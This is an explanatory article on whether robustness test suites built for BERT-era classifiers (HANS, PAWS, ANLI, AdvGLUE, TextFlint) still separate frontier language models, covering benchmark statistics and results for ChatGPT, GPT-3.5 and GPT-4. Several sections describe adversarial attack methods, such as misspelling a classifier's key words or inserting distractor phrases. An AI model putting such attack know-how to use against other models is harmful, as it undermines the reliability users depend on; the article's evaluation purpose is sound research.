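# Whether text robustness tests built before large language models still separate frontier models

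## The test suites built before large language models

A robustness suite is a fixed set of test items, or software that generates them, meant to show whether a language model's answers hold up when the text changes. Researchers built many of the best-known suites between about 2017 and 2021 to test text classifiers, which read a sentence or a pair of sentences and return one label from a short list. These classifiers were often built on BERT, a Google model. The suites exposed weaknesses that ordinary test scores had hidden, and people still run them on very different systems, including frontier models (the most capable models available at a given date). Whether the suites can still tell those models apart depends a good deal on which weaknesses their builders meant to catch.

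### How a BERT-era classifier learned its task

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a procedure with two stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the network reads about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from English Wikipedia and a corpus of books. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces, hides most of them, and has the network predict them from the text on both sides. The network also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source document.

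Next, in fine-tuning, the researchers add a small output layer, with a set of weights for each possible label, and continue training every parameter on labelled examples of a single task. The output layer gives each label a probability, and the most probable label is the answer. Fine-tuning takes at most an hour on a single unit of Google's specialised hardware. It produces a separate model for each task, so a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews can only judge film reviews.

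Many of the tasks came from *GLUE* (2018), in which Wang, Singh and colleagues collected nine existing datasets. Four types of task are relevant here.

| Task | What the model reads | What it returns | Usual dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | A premise and a hypothesis | Entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction or neutral | MNLI |
| Sentiment | A sentence from a film review | Positive or negative | SST-2 |
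| Paraphrase detection | Two questions from the website Quora | Same meaning or not | QQP |
| Reading comprehension | A question and a passage | The stretch of the passage that answers the question | SQuAD |

GLUE includes SQuAD only in a modified form, QNLI, in which the task is to determine whether a given sentence contains the answer to a question.

BERT did well on all of these, and its larger version reached 86.7% on MNLI. But such a score doesn't show how the classifier reached its answers, and NLI provides the clearest example of why this matters. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which follows from it. A classifier can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If the two people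 in the premise are swapped to give "The actor was paid by the judge", the words still match but the hypothesis no longer follows. A classifier that relies on word overlap still answers "entailment", which is now wrong.

A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. The 261 are weak counter-evidence, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a classifier can handle those with another crude rule about negation. Training rewards the right label however the network reaches it, so it doesn't favour a harder method. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned scored 84% on MNLI but 16% on word-overlap items where the rule gives the wrong answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

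BERT's failures seem to have come mostly from its training data rather than the network itself. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the kind missing from the training set, the failures almost disappeared. Some of that improvement could come from memorised sentence patterns, because BERT still failed on several patterns that they had held back from the added data. But Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, saw much the same in paraphrase detection, where about 12,000 extra training pairs raised BERT's score on their test from 33% to 85%.

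Word overlap was one cue among several. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses in the big NLI datasets had habits, such as adding "not" when asked for a contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier could do well without seeing the premise. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted every noun from the MNLI test items and found that BERT still got 69.8% of them right, against 83.7% with the nouns. The remaining verbs and adjectives presumably support some valid inferences, but many of the altered pairs make almost no sense to a human reader.

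### Three ways of building a harder test

One way to find such weaknesses is to pay people to look for them. For ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave crowd workers a passage and a target label and had them write a hypothesis that a live model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times later. When the model slipped, other people checked that the worker's label was right. An invented item of this kind:

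> Passage: The bakery on Mill Lane opens at seven on weekdays and at nine on Saturdays. It stays shut on Sundays.
> Hypothesis: The Mill Lane bakery sells bread every morning of the week. (Contradiction)

Nothing in the hypothesis looks negative, so a classifier that hunts for negation may well miss the contradiction.

ANLI's test set contains only verified model mistakes, so the BERT model that workers attacked in the first round scored 0% on that round's test by construction. RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT with ordinary NLI training, scored 47.6% on the same items, where chance is 33%. Part of ANLI's difficulty is therefore specific to the models it was built against, and only a new measurement can show how much of it carries over to a quite different model.

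A test builder can also start from a guess about the shortcut and write items to defeat it. HANS, the dataset of McCoy and colleagues, does this with templates. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] near the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Filling the slots might give "The gardener near the plumber sneezed" and "The plumber sneezed", which does not follow from the premise. A program can produce a thousand such pairs from one template. For PAWS, software reorders the words of a real sentence, a language model picks out the fluent results, and human raters decide whether the two sentences still mean the same. An invented example is the pair "Is strong tea better than weak coffee?" and "Is weak tea better than strong coffee?"

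These edits usually change the correct answer, so a good model usually has to notice them and change its answer. In PAWS, raters judged 88% of the scrambled Wikipedia pairs not to be paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues balanced the set by translating sentences into German and back, which mostly preserves meaning.

Automatic perturbation does the reverse. A program makes a label-preserving perturbation, a change such as a typo or a paraphrase that should leave the correct answer the same, so a good model's prediction should not change. "The acting is wonderful throughout" becomes "The acting is w0nderful throughout", and the review is still positive. Two suites from 2021 apply the idea differently. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) built the AdvGLUE suite mostly with attack algorithms, which typically find the words that weigh most in a classifier's prediction and alter them.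 It kept the automatic attacks that fooled BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models alike. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) released a toolkit of the same name, in which most edits are blind, meaning that the software inserts errors such as keyboard slips or scanning mistakes without consulting any model. AdvGLUE is thus close to a worst case for the classifiers of its day, while TextFlint's blind edits are closer to everyday noise.

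Many machine-made edits are flawed. Wang and colleagues found that around 90% of the examples their algorithms generated either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too, and they had people filter the set before release. If an edit makes an item's label wrong, a model loses marks for a sensible answer.

The boundaries between these methods are not strict. AdvGLUE borrows some items from ANLI, for instance, and some from template-based tests.

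### Fixed sets and perturbation libraries

ANLI, HANS, PAWS and AdvGLUE are adversarial sets, which are published datasets whose items were built or selected to make models fail. Because everyone who uses a set runs the same items, scores from 2021 and 2026 may be comparable, and people need to check the labels only once. But the items don't get harder as models improve, and because they are on the public internet, they can end up in a later model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Nie and colleagues anticipated the first problem and proposed collecting new rounds indefinitely, each against a stronger model, but the three rounds they published are still static.

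A perturbation library is software that applies edits to whatever data the user supplies, called the seed data. TextFlint takes a file of examples and a configuration file specifying which edits to apply and how heavily. *TextAttack* (2020) describes a toolkit that collects more than 15 published attack methods and runs them against any model on any dataset. In one of its examples, switching to a French synonym dictionary makes an attack designed for English work on French text. Because the seed data can be only a week old, a library offers a way to avoid contamination that a fixed test set does not.

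Two laboratories that use the same library with different seed data or typo rates have run different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Nobody has checked the new items by hand, either, unless the user has. TextFlint computes automatic quality scores, such as how far the edited text departs from the original, but a sentence can score as close to the original and mean the opposite. TextFlint also includes transformed versions of 24 well-known datasets, but anyone who uses those is again using a fixed test set.

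Some methods in these libraries also need more than the model's answer. TextFlint's attack recipes use the tested model's prediction scores to guide the search. A BERT classifier always provides these scores, but a commercial chat service that returns only text doesn't. Testers of such a service can only use edits that aren't guided by scores or attacks prepared against another model.

### Four measures on ten items

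In an invented example, a tester runs two sentiment classifiers on ten film-review sentences, each in its original form and in a version with typos.

| | Model A, original | Model A, typos | Model B, original | Model B, typos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items 1 to 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Items 4 to 9 | right | right | right | right |
| Item 10 | wrong | right | right | right |
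| Total right | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Clean accuracy is the share of original items a model answers correctly, which is 90% for A and 70% for B. Perturbed accuracy is the share of altered items it answers correctly, which is 70% for both. The performance drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, or 20 points for A and 0 for B. Consistency is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer under every version, right or wrong. A keeps its answer on items 4 to 9, so it scores 60%. B scores 100% because it keeps its answer on every item, including the three it gets wrong both times.

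On the same ten items, then, the models tie on perturbed accuracy, A is better on clean accuracy, and B is better on drop and consistency. Three of A's answers went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right, so its drop is only two items, while consistency counts all four changes. But a model that answered "positive" to everything would be perfectly consistent and useless. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, correct for chance agreement by using Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If A says "positive" half the time on both versions, chance agreement is 50%, and its 60% consistency becomes a kappa of 0.2.

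All this assumes that each altered item has an original. ANLI's items have none, since people wrote them from scratch. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on ANLI or HANS with its accuracy on MNLI, but the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the datasets as well as the model's fragility. Weber and colleagues raise this doubt about their own comparison.

### What changes when the model writes its answer

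Developers first pre-train a large language model on a great deal of text, as with BERT, to produce a base model. They then train it to follow written instructions. For a reasoning model, they also train it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A tester who wants sentiment labels puts the request in a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, instead of fine-tuning the model. The model replies in text.

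This removes the main way BERT picked up its shortcuts. Weber and colleagues compared RoBERTa models fine-tuned on ordinary datasets with prompted LLaMA models and their instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca, on inference, paraphrase and reading comprehension. They plotted each model's score on adversarial data against its score on ordinary data and fitted a line through the origin, so that a slope of 1 would mean no loss. The prompted models came significantly closer to 1 on every task, although their scores were lower overall. The slopes were still below 1, but part of the gap disappeared when the comparison controlled for the difficulty of the test data. These models date from 2023, and prompting does not rule out shortcuts. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), still lists reliance on word overlap among the sources of failure. But a test designed to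 detect habits learned from MNLI may detect fewer of them in a model that was never fine-tuned on MNLI.

The prompt is also a new thing to perturb, since a fine-tuned classifier received only the premise and the hypothesis, while a prompted model receives instructions as well. Weber and colleagues searched 1,536 combinations of model, prompt and examples on ANLI and found that the wording of the instruction had by far the largest effect on the model's behaviour. An ANLI score for a prompted model therefore reflects both the model and the prompt. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites earlier advice to report results across several plausible formats for this reason.

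Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity lies in the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to the scoring. Rigid matching rules marked correct answers as wrong because the model had phrased them differently. This could not happen with BERT, because its output layer always produced one of the permitted labels. Free-text replies have to go through a parser, a program that finds the answer in the reply and sometimes makes mistakes.

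The mistakes can be large. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics, using three rules to extract answers from the same replies. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37%, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. The looser search is plainly a poor rule, so the 36-point spread overstates what a careful tester would see. The 2.5-point difference between the two better rules is harder to dismiss, since strong models can differ by less.

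The error also varies between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often the parser failed to read models' replies to multiple-choice questions. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it failed on 47.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, and on 5.2% in an easy science test. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 1.3% and 0.0%. A ranking of these two models on MMLU-Pro would therefore partly reflect how well they format their replies.

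A tester who caps replies at a few tokens, which is sensible for a one-word label, may cut a reasoning model off before it has answered. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), short caps left about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models without a readable answer. Letting the models finish and then extracting the choice in a separate step raised the readable share to at least 96%. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes a similar remedy, in which the model regenerates its final answer after the reasoning, and reports higher scores than with hand-written extraction rules. It also points out that such rules can go wrong when a model reconsiders its answer halfway through.

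Some replies will stay unreadable whatever the tester does, and there is no agreed way to count them. *PetriBench* (2026) counts them as wrong, while *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of the accuracy calculation. Suppose Model A in the ten-item example is now a chat model that gets nine of ten originals and seven of ten typo versions right, and two of its three misses on the typo versions are replies that the parser could not read. Counting those two replies as wrong gives a perturbed accuracy of 70% and a drop of 20 points, while leaving them out gives seven in eight, or 87.5%, and a drop of 2.5 points.

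## How to tell whether a test still separates the best models

Two models rarely get exactly the same score on a test, but part of the gap is luck, because another sample of items might have suited the other model better. A test has discriminative power when the differences between models exceed this measurement error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of discriminative power that anyone can compute from published scores, and reports it for 60 widely used text benchmarks.

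### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models cluster well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite an example in their conference slides for the same paper, the first version of a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI. The definition doesn't use human scores, partly because good human baselines are often missing and partly because two models that both outscore people can still differ from each other.

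Saturation and stagnation mean different things for a robustness suite. If the top models have saturated a set of typo-ridden reviews, they cope with the typos about as well as the labels allow, whereas if the set has stagnated, they may all be failing on the same third of the reviews.

It is hard to tell which state a test is in because nobody knows the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score observed so far as a stand-in. This means that when the top five models score close together, they are automatically close to the ceiling, so the index Akhtar and colleagues calculate measures only clustering. The index runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.99 for LiveBench, a regularly refreshed benchmark whose top five models score about 79%, within 1.09 points of each other. It is 0.92 for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the top five score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues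 had to look at the LiveBench score itself, not just the index, to interpret the result as probable stagnation.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates a benchmark's resistance to saturation by its remaining headroom. By headroom alone, LiveBench would look much healthier than MATH-500, although neither separates its top models.

Scores can also level off well below 100% because models have reached the highest score the test allows. Majumdar (2026) applied the index to question-answering sets in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* and found high saturation well below a perfect score on two of the more ambiguous ones, Natural Questions and QuAC. He attributes such plateaus to information missing from the questions. Wrong labels would have much the same effect. If 8% of the labels in an adversarial set are wrong, a model that understands every item will score about 92%. Someone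 has to read the items that the top models miss to find such errors.

### The saturation index, step by step

The index needs the best score on the leaderboard (s₁), the fifth-best (s₅) and the number of test items (n). The first step estimates how far the gap between the two scores could move by chance, which is its standard error:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff ], where n_eff = n^0.5

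The effective number of items, n_eff, is the square root of the actual number. R is the gap divided by its standard error, (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and the index is exp(−R²). If all five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when the index is 0.9 or more, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that.

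Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 85% on a test with 1,200 items, the size of ANLI's third round. The numerator under the root is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175. The denominator, n_eff, is the square root of 1,200, or 34.6, so the standard error is √(0.2175 / 34.6), or 7.9 points. R is then 5 / 7.9 = 0.63, and the index is 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for two other suites, using the same invented scores, and adds the result when n_eff equals n.

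| Test size borrowed from | Items | Effective items | Index with n^0.5 | Index with full n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvGLUE, QQP development set | 78 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 35 | 0.67 | near 0 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 173 | 0.14 | near 0 |

The same two scores can therefore mean very high saturation or almost none, depending on the size of the test and the exponent.

### How much depends on the exponent

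Akhtar and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would all have tiny standard errors and low indices. That is a reason to want a scale that spreads out the 60 benchmarks, but it doesn't show how noisy any one of them is. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items with the full n, but sixteen times as many with the square root. On 1,200 items, the textbook standard error of the gap is 1.3 points, while the index uses 7.9.

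Some allowance for extra noise is reasonable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the true errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. But the square root multiplies the textbook error by 3 on 78 items, by 6 on 1,200 and by 13 on 30,000, which is more than this correction requires at every size in the table.

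Using the full n also causes a problem, because the index sorts the models by score and compares the first with the fifth, and luck alone spreads sorted scores out. If five models were equally good and made their mistakes independently, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 1.6 standard errors. That gap gives an index of about 0.07, which counts as "low saturation" even though the test could not separate the models.

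The bins also fit poorly with ordinary significance testing. Akhtar and colleagues treat top models as statistically similar when the gap is at most 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or more. By that criterion, the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of 2,500 questions, are statistically similar, with R = 1.23 and an index of 0.22. Yet they describe the exam as retaining strong discriminative power. If n_eff is set to 2,500, R rises to about 8.7 and the gap is far too large to be chance. For MATH-500, using the full n would lower the index from 0.92 to 0.14, which also counts as "low saturation", even though the one-point gap is only 1.4 textbook standard errors and so not significant.

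When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root of n with the full n, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed in the same bin. The index is thus reasonable for ranking benchmarks, but judging a single suite requires the scores, the item count and a proper error estimate.

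### Items made from one template

The textbook formula assumes that each item is an independent draw. This assumption fails badly for HANS, whose 30,000 items come from 30 templates, with a thousand items each. A model that mishandles "The gardener near the plumber sneezed" will probably mishandle "The lawyer near the senator laughed" for the same reason, so the second item adds little information.

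A standard correction for clustered items divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. If ρ is 0, HANS counts as 30,000 items. If ρ is 0.1, it counts as about 300, and if a model gets each template's items either all right or all wrong, it counts as 30. The square root gives 173, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.17, a plausible value for HANS. But people wrote ANLI's hypotheses by hand, and the square root cuts 1,200 of them to 35, which is hard to defend even though some share a passage or an author. The right discount depends on how people built the test, so one exponent can't suit both HANS and ANLI.

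Perturbation libraries have the same problem. A tester who makes ten typo versions of each of 100 reviews has 1,000 items but only 100 reviews. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles this for paraphrases by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. For HANS, the tester would draw 30 templates at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the gap between two models on that draw. The tester would repeat this several thousand times and use the spread of the gaps as the error.

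This larger error applies to claims about word-order shortcuts in general, because the 30 templates are a sample of them. Someone who only wants to compare models on those 30 templates can treat the templates as fixed, and a thousand items per template will then give a precise estimate of each model's performance on each template.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Both models answer the same items, and some items are hard for every model, but the index treats the two scores as if they came from different tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends using the difference between the models' scores on each question instead of their two averages.

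Suppose Model A gets 1,080 of 1,200 items right (90%) and Model B gets 1,056 (88%).

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 1,038 | 42 |
| A wrong | 18 | 102 |

The models agree on 1,140 of the 1,200 items, and those items can't help to rank them. The paired test therefore uses only the other 60, of which A wins 42 and B wins 18. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would turn up about three times in a thousand. The unpaired formula uses all 1,200 items and gives the two-point gap a standard error of 1.3 points, so by that test the gap could easily be luck.

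The gain from comparing two models on the same items depends on how many mistakes they share. The variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, so shared mistakes reduce the gap's standard error. Frontier models that learned from similar text may well share many mistakes. Capable models all miss an item with a wrong label, so it adds nothing to the gap.

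Even a paired comparison can't detect small differences on a very small test. On 78 items, if model A scores about 90% and model B about 85%, A has 70 right answers and B has 66. At best for A, it gets everything that B gets and four more. But if the models were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight. Six disagreements, all in A's favour, are the fewest that would get below the usual 5% threshold. A lead of fewer than six items, or 7.7 points, can therefore never be significant at that level on this test, however the answers overlap.

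A chat model can also give different answers to the same item on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it puts the standard error of a single model's score at 4 points when the model solves half of them. Comparing two models problem by problem and averaging several attempts per problem can cut the standard error of the difference to between 1 and 2 points. Averaging reduces only the noise in the answers, so running a 78-item test a hundred times doesn't make up for having so few items.

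All of this requires each model's answer to each item, but leaderboards usually publish only totals. Adding an error bar to each score wouldn't solve the problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that the error of a comparison depends on the pair of models, so in general one error bar per model can't work for every comparison. Akhtar and colleagues worked from leaderboards, so an unpaired index was the natural choice for them, but it will sometimes make a test look more saturated than its item-level results would.

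### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues took most of their 60 benchmarks from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, generally keeping those that appeared in at least five. The final list includes GLUE, as well as HellaSwag and Winogrande, two common-sense tests from 2019 whose builders filtered out items that the models of the day found easy. But the only older robustness suite on the list is ANLI, which isn't one of the five benchmarks they examine in detail. AdvGLUE, HANS, PAWS and TextFlint are missing. The study's overall figures are therefore mostly evidence about other kinds of test.

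Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 show high or very high saturation. This count depends on the exponent. Using the full n would lower every index, and therefore the count. The 29 include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) found that age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the benchmark properties were modeled together. Age on its own was a weak predictor, with 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past 24 months saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, and the trend was not statistically significant. Most of the suites from 2017 to 2021 are now more than 60 months old, so age alone gives each of those not much more than a 50% chance of being saturated.

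The result for test size follows partly from the index's formula, in which a larger number of items (n) lowers the index even when the scores stay the same, as the worked example shows. The finding is sensible because larger tests detect smaller differences, but it isn't independent evidence that large tests stay useful for longer.

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from keeping a test set private, although many people expect private sets to last longer because they should avoid contamination. They advise benchmark builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If saturation had nothing to do with privacy, four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about one time in 15. So even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Another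 copy of the paper lists eight private benchmarks, still a small group, and reaches the same conclusion. The finding therefore doesn't rule out a benefit. It also provides little evidence about whether models have memorised the published adversarial sets, which takes a different kind of test.

An index can also cover only models with published scores, which is a bigger problem for old tests because developers stop reporting them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, or on MATH-500. It also warns that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since developers may drop a test because of its cost or because it doesn't make their model look good. The top five models on an old leaderboard may therefore just be the last five that anyone tested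 on it.

### Why a test can rank weak models and fail among strong ones

How well a test separates models always depends on which models are being compared. Suppose frontier models all answer 1,170 of a test's 1,200 items correctly and are marked wrong on another 20 because the labels are wrong. Only 10 items could then separate them. If one model gets eight of these right and another gets four, their scores are 98.2% and 97.8%, and a four-item difference is too small to establish even with a paired statistical test. A weak model that gets 700 items right scores 58%, which is clearly below both without any statistical test.

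Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes the same effect for single items. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) used it to compare language test sets, including ANLI, in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*. In a common version of the theory, the chance P that a model of ability θ gets an item right is 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates models around that difficulty. The item gives a²P(1 − P) of information about the model's ability. This is largest when the model has a 50% chance of getting the item right, and about 13 times smaller when the chance is 98%. An item that was useful for measuring BERT may therefore give almost no information about a frontier model that nearly always gets it right.

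A test can also be too hard to separate models. If every model is guessing on the items, their scores cluster around chance. The same items may still separate a later generation of models.

A study of small, medium and large models can find a near-perfect correlation between size and score even when the test can't separate the two best models, because most of the correlation comes from the gap between the weak models and the strong ones. To find out whether the test separates the best models, a tester has to compare them with each other, preferably item by item.

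Akhtar and colleagues suggest reporting results by subgroup, since an average can hide large differences on particular kinds of item. For a robustness suite, the obvious subgroups are the types of edit, such as typos, synonyms and reordered sentences. But each subgroup has fewer items, which makes differences between models harder to detect. Splitting the 78 QQP items evenly among five types of edit would leave about 16 per type, and a model would need to lead by at least six items, or 38 points, before a paired test could show that it was better.

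## AdvGLUE from BERT-era models to GPT-4o and Qwen3

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index doesn't cover AdvGLUE, so the evidence on AdvGLUE comes from studies that ran it on particular models. Three of these studies cover the years from the first ChatGPT to GPT-4o and Qwen3. Their scores aren't directly comparable with each other because they used different prompts and sometimes different parts of AdvGLUE, but each study tested several models in the same way.

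### How the builders made and filtered the items

Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to items from five GLUE tasks: SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. RTE is a small inference set in which the hypothesis either follows from the premise or doesn't.

Five of the methods change words. TextBugger, for example, misspells the words that matter most to a classifier, while BERT-ATTACK replaces them with words that BERT predicts would fit. Another five change whole sentences. Some rephrase the sentence, and others add a distraction, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true" repeated five times. The last four reuse items that people wrote, directly or through templates, for earlier tests.

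Wang and colleagues kept an automatic attack only if it fooled all three of their target models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models). They also dropped word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining item, which stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the original label.

Wang and colleagues' figure of around 90% invalid or ambiguous examples appears to include examples removed by automatic filters as well as those rejected by crowd workers. The filters removed 60 to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. Of the rest, the crowd workers disagreed too much about 30 to 40% and agreed on a different label for another 20 to 30%. They therefore still rejected about 50 to 70% of the examples they reviewed.

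Some of the items that survived are not clear-cut. Wang and colleagues compared one randomly chosen worker's answer with the majority label, and the two matched 85% of the time on QNLI and 92% on RTE. At least four of the five workers had to agree on each item, so the match rate can't fall much below 80%, and 85% implies that one worker dissented on about three-quarters of the QNLI items. A model that misses such an item may just have given the dissenter's answer.

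AdvGLUE's hidden test set contains about 90% of its items (4,978), and outsiders can use it only by uploading a model to a server. The remaining 10% is a public development set.

### What the set separated in 2021

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six well-known models on the ordinary GLUE training data and ran them on the hidden test set.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Drop in points |
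| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

The five models other than BERT are within 3 points of each other on GLUE but spread over 19 points on AdvGLUE. ELECTRA has the best GLUE score and the second-worst AdvGLUE score. With nearly 5,000 items, the sampling error of an average is about a point, so in 2021 AdvGLUE separated models well where GLUE no longer did.

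The table also shows that the attacks transferred to models they weren't built against. ELECTRA did worse than RoBERTa, even though the attacks were built against RoBERTa and not ELECTRA. But all six models had learned their tasks from the same GLUE training data, so they may have picked up the same shortcuts. The result doesn't show that the attacks would transfer to a model without that training.

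### ChatGPT on the public items

A different team ran the first test of that kind, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave ten models the AdvGLUE development set without any worked examples. The experiment was small because ChatGPT had no API yet. The team processed some of the models' replies by hand.

The figures reported as "attack success rate" match the share of wrong answers, with random guessing at 50% on two-choice tasks. The table converts them to accuracy and compares ChatGPT with text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The last column gives the 95% margin of error from the standard formula.

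| Task | Items | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | Margin for ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 148 | 55.4 | 60.1 | ±7.9 |
| MNLI | 121 | 55.4 | 67.8 | ±8.3 |
| QNLI | 148 | 61.5 | 65.5 | ±7.7 |
| QQP | 78 | 44.9 | 82.0 | ±8.5 |
| RTE | 81 | 65.4 | 75.3 | ±9.4 |

ChatGPT had the best score of the ten models on every task, but several of its leads are small. It beat text-davinci-003 by seven sentences on SST-2 and six items on QNLI, and by the unpaired formula either lead could easily be luck. Its 37-point lead over text-davinci-003 on QQP is unlikely to be luck, but text-davinci-003 scored below chance on that task. The older text-davinci-002 got 71.8% on QQP, only eight items behind ChatGPT, and that difference is also within the noise.

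Across all tasks combined, ChatGPT got 393 of the 576 items right (68%) and text-davinci-003 got 328 (57%), a gap of four standard errors. The development set could therefore separate these two models overall, but not reliably on individual tasks.

Some of the weaker models may not have been doing the tasks at all. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and BLOOM (176 billion) have identical scores on all five AdvGLUE tasks. Most likely, each model gave the same answer to every example in a task, in which case its score only measures how often that answer was correct.

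The study also doesn't report accuracy on the unaltered versions of these items, so it can't show how much of ChatGPT's 32% error rate came from the attacks. The development set was already public, so some of the models may have seen it in training.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the hidden test set

A few months later, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's much larger hidden test set. The team included several of AdvGLUE's builders. The tests again included no worked examples, and the models were also tested on the corresponding unaltered GLUE items. The scores below are for the simplest of three prompts. The MNLI row averages the task's two halves, which the overall average counts separately.

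| Task | Altered items | GPT-3.5 clean | GPT-3.5 altered | GPT-4 clean | GPT-4 altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 1,420 | 84.2 | 62.6 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| MNLI | 1,864 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 82.1 | 69.0 |
| QNLI | 968 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| QQP | 422 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| RTE | 304 | 85.9 | 81.9 | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| Average | 4,978 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

GPT-4 leads by 10.8 points on the altered items, with a standard error of about one point. This is probably a slight underestimate of the error, because many items are different attacks on the same sentence. On SST-2, for example, about 1,260 of the 1,420 altered items come from fewer than 800 original reviews. Even so, AdvGLUE clearly separated these two models.

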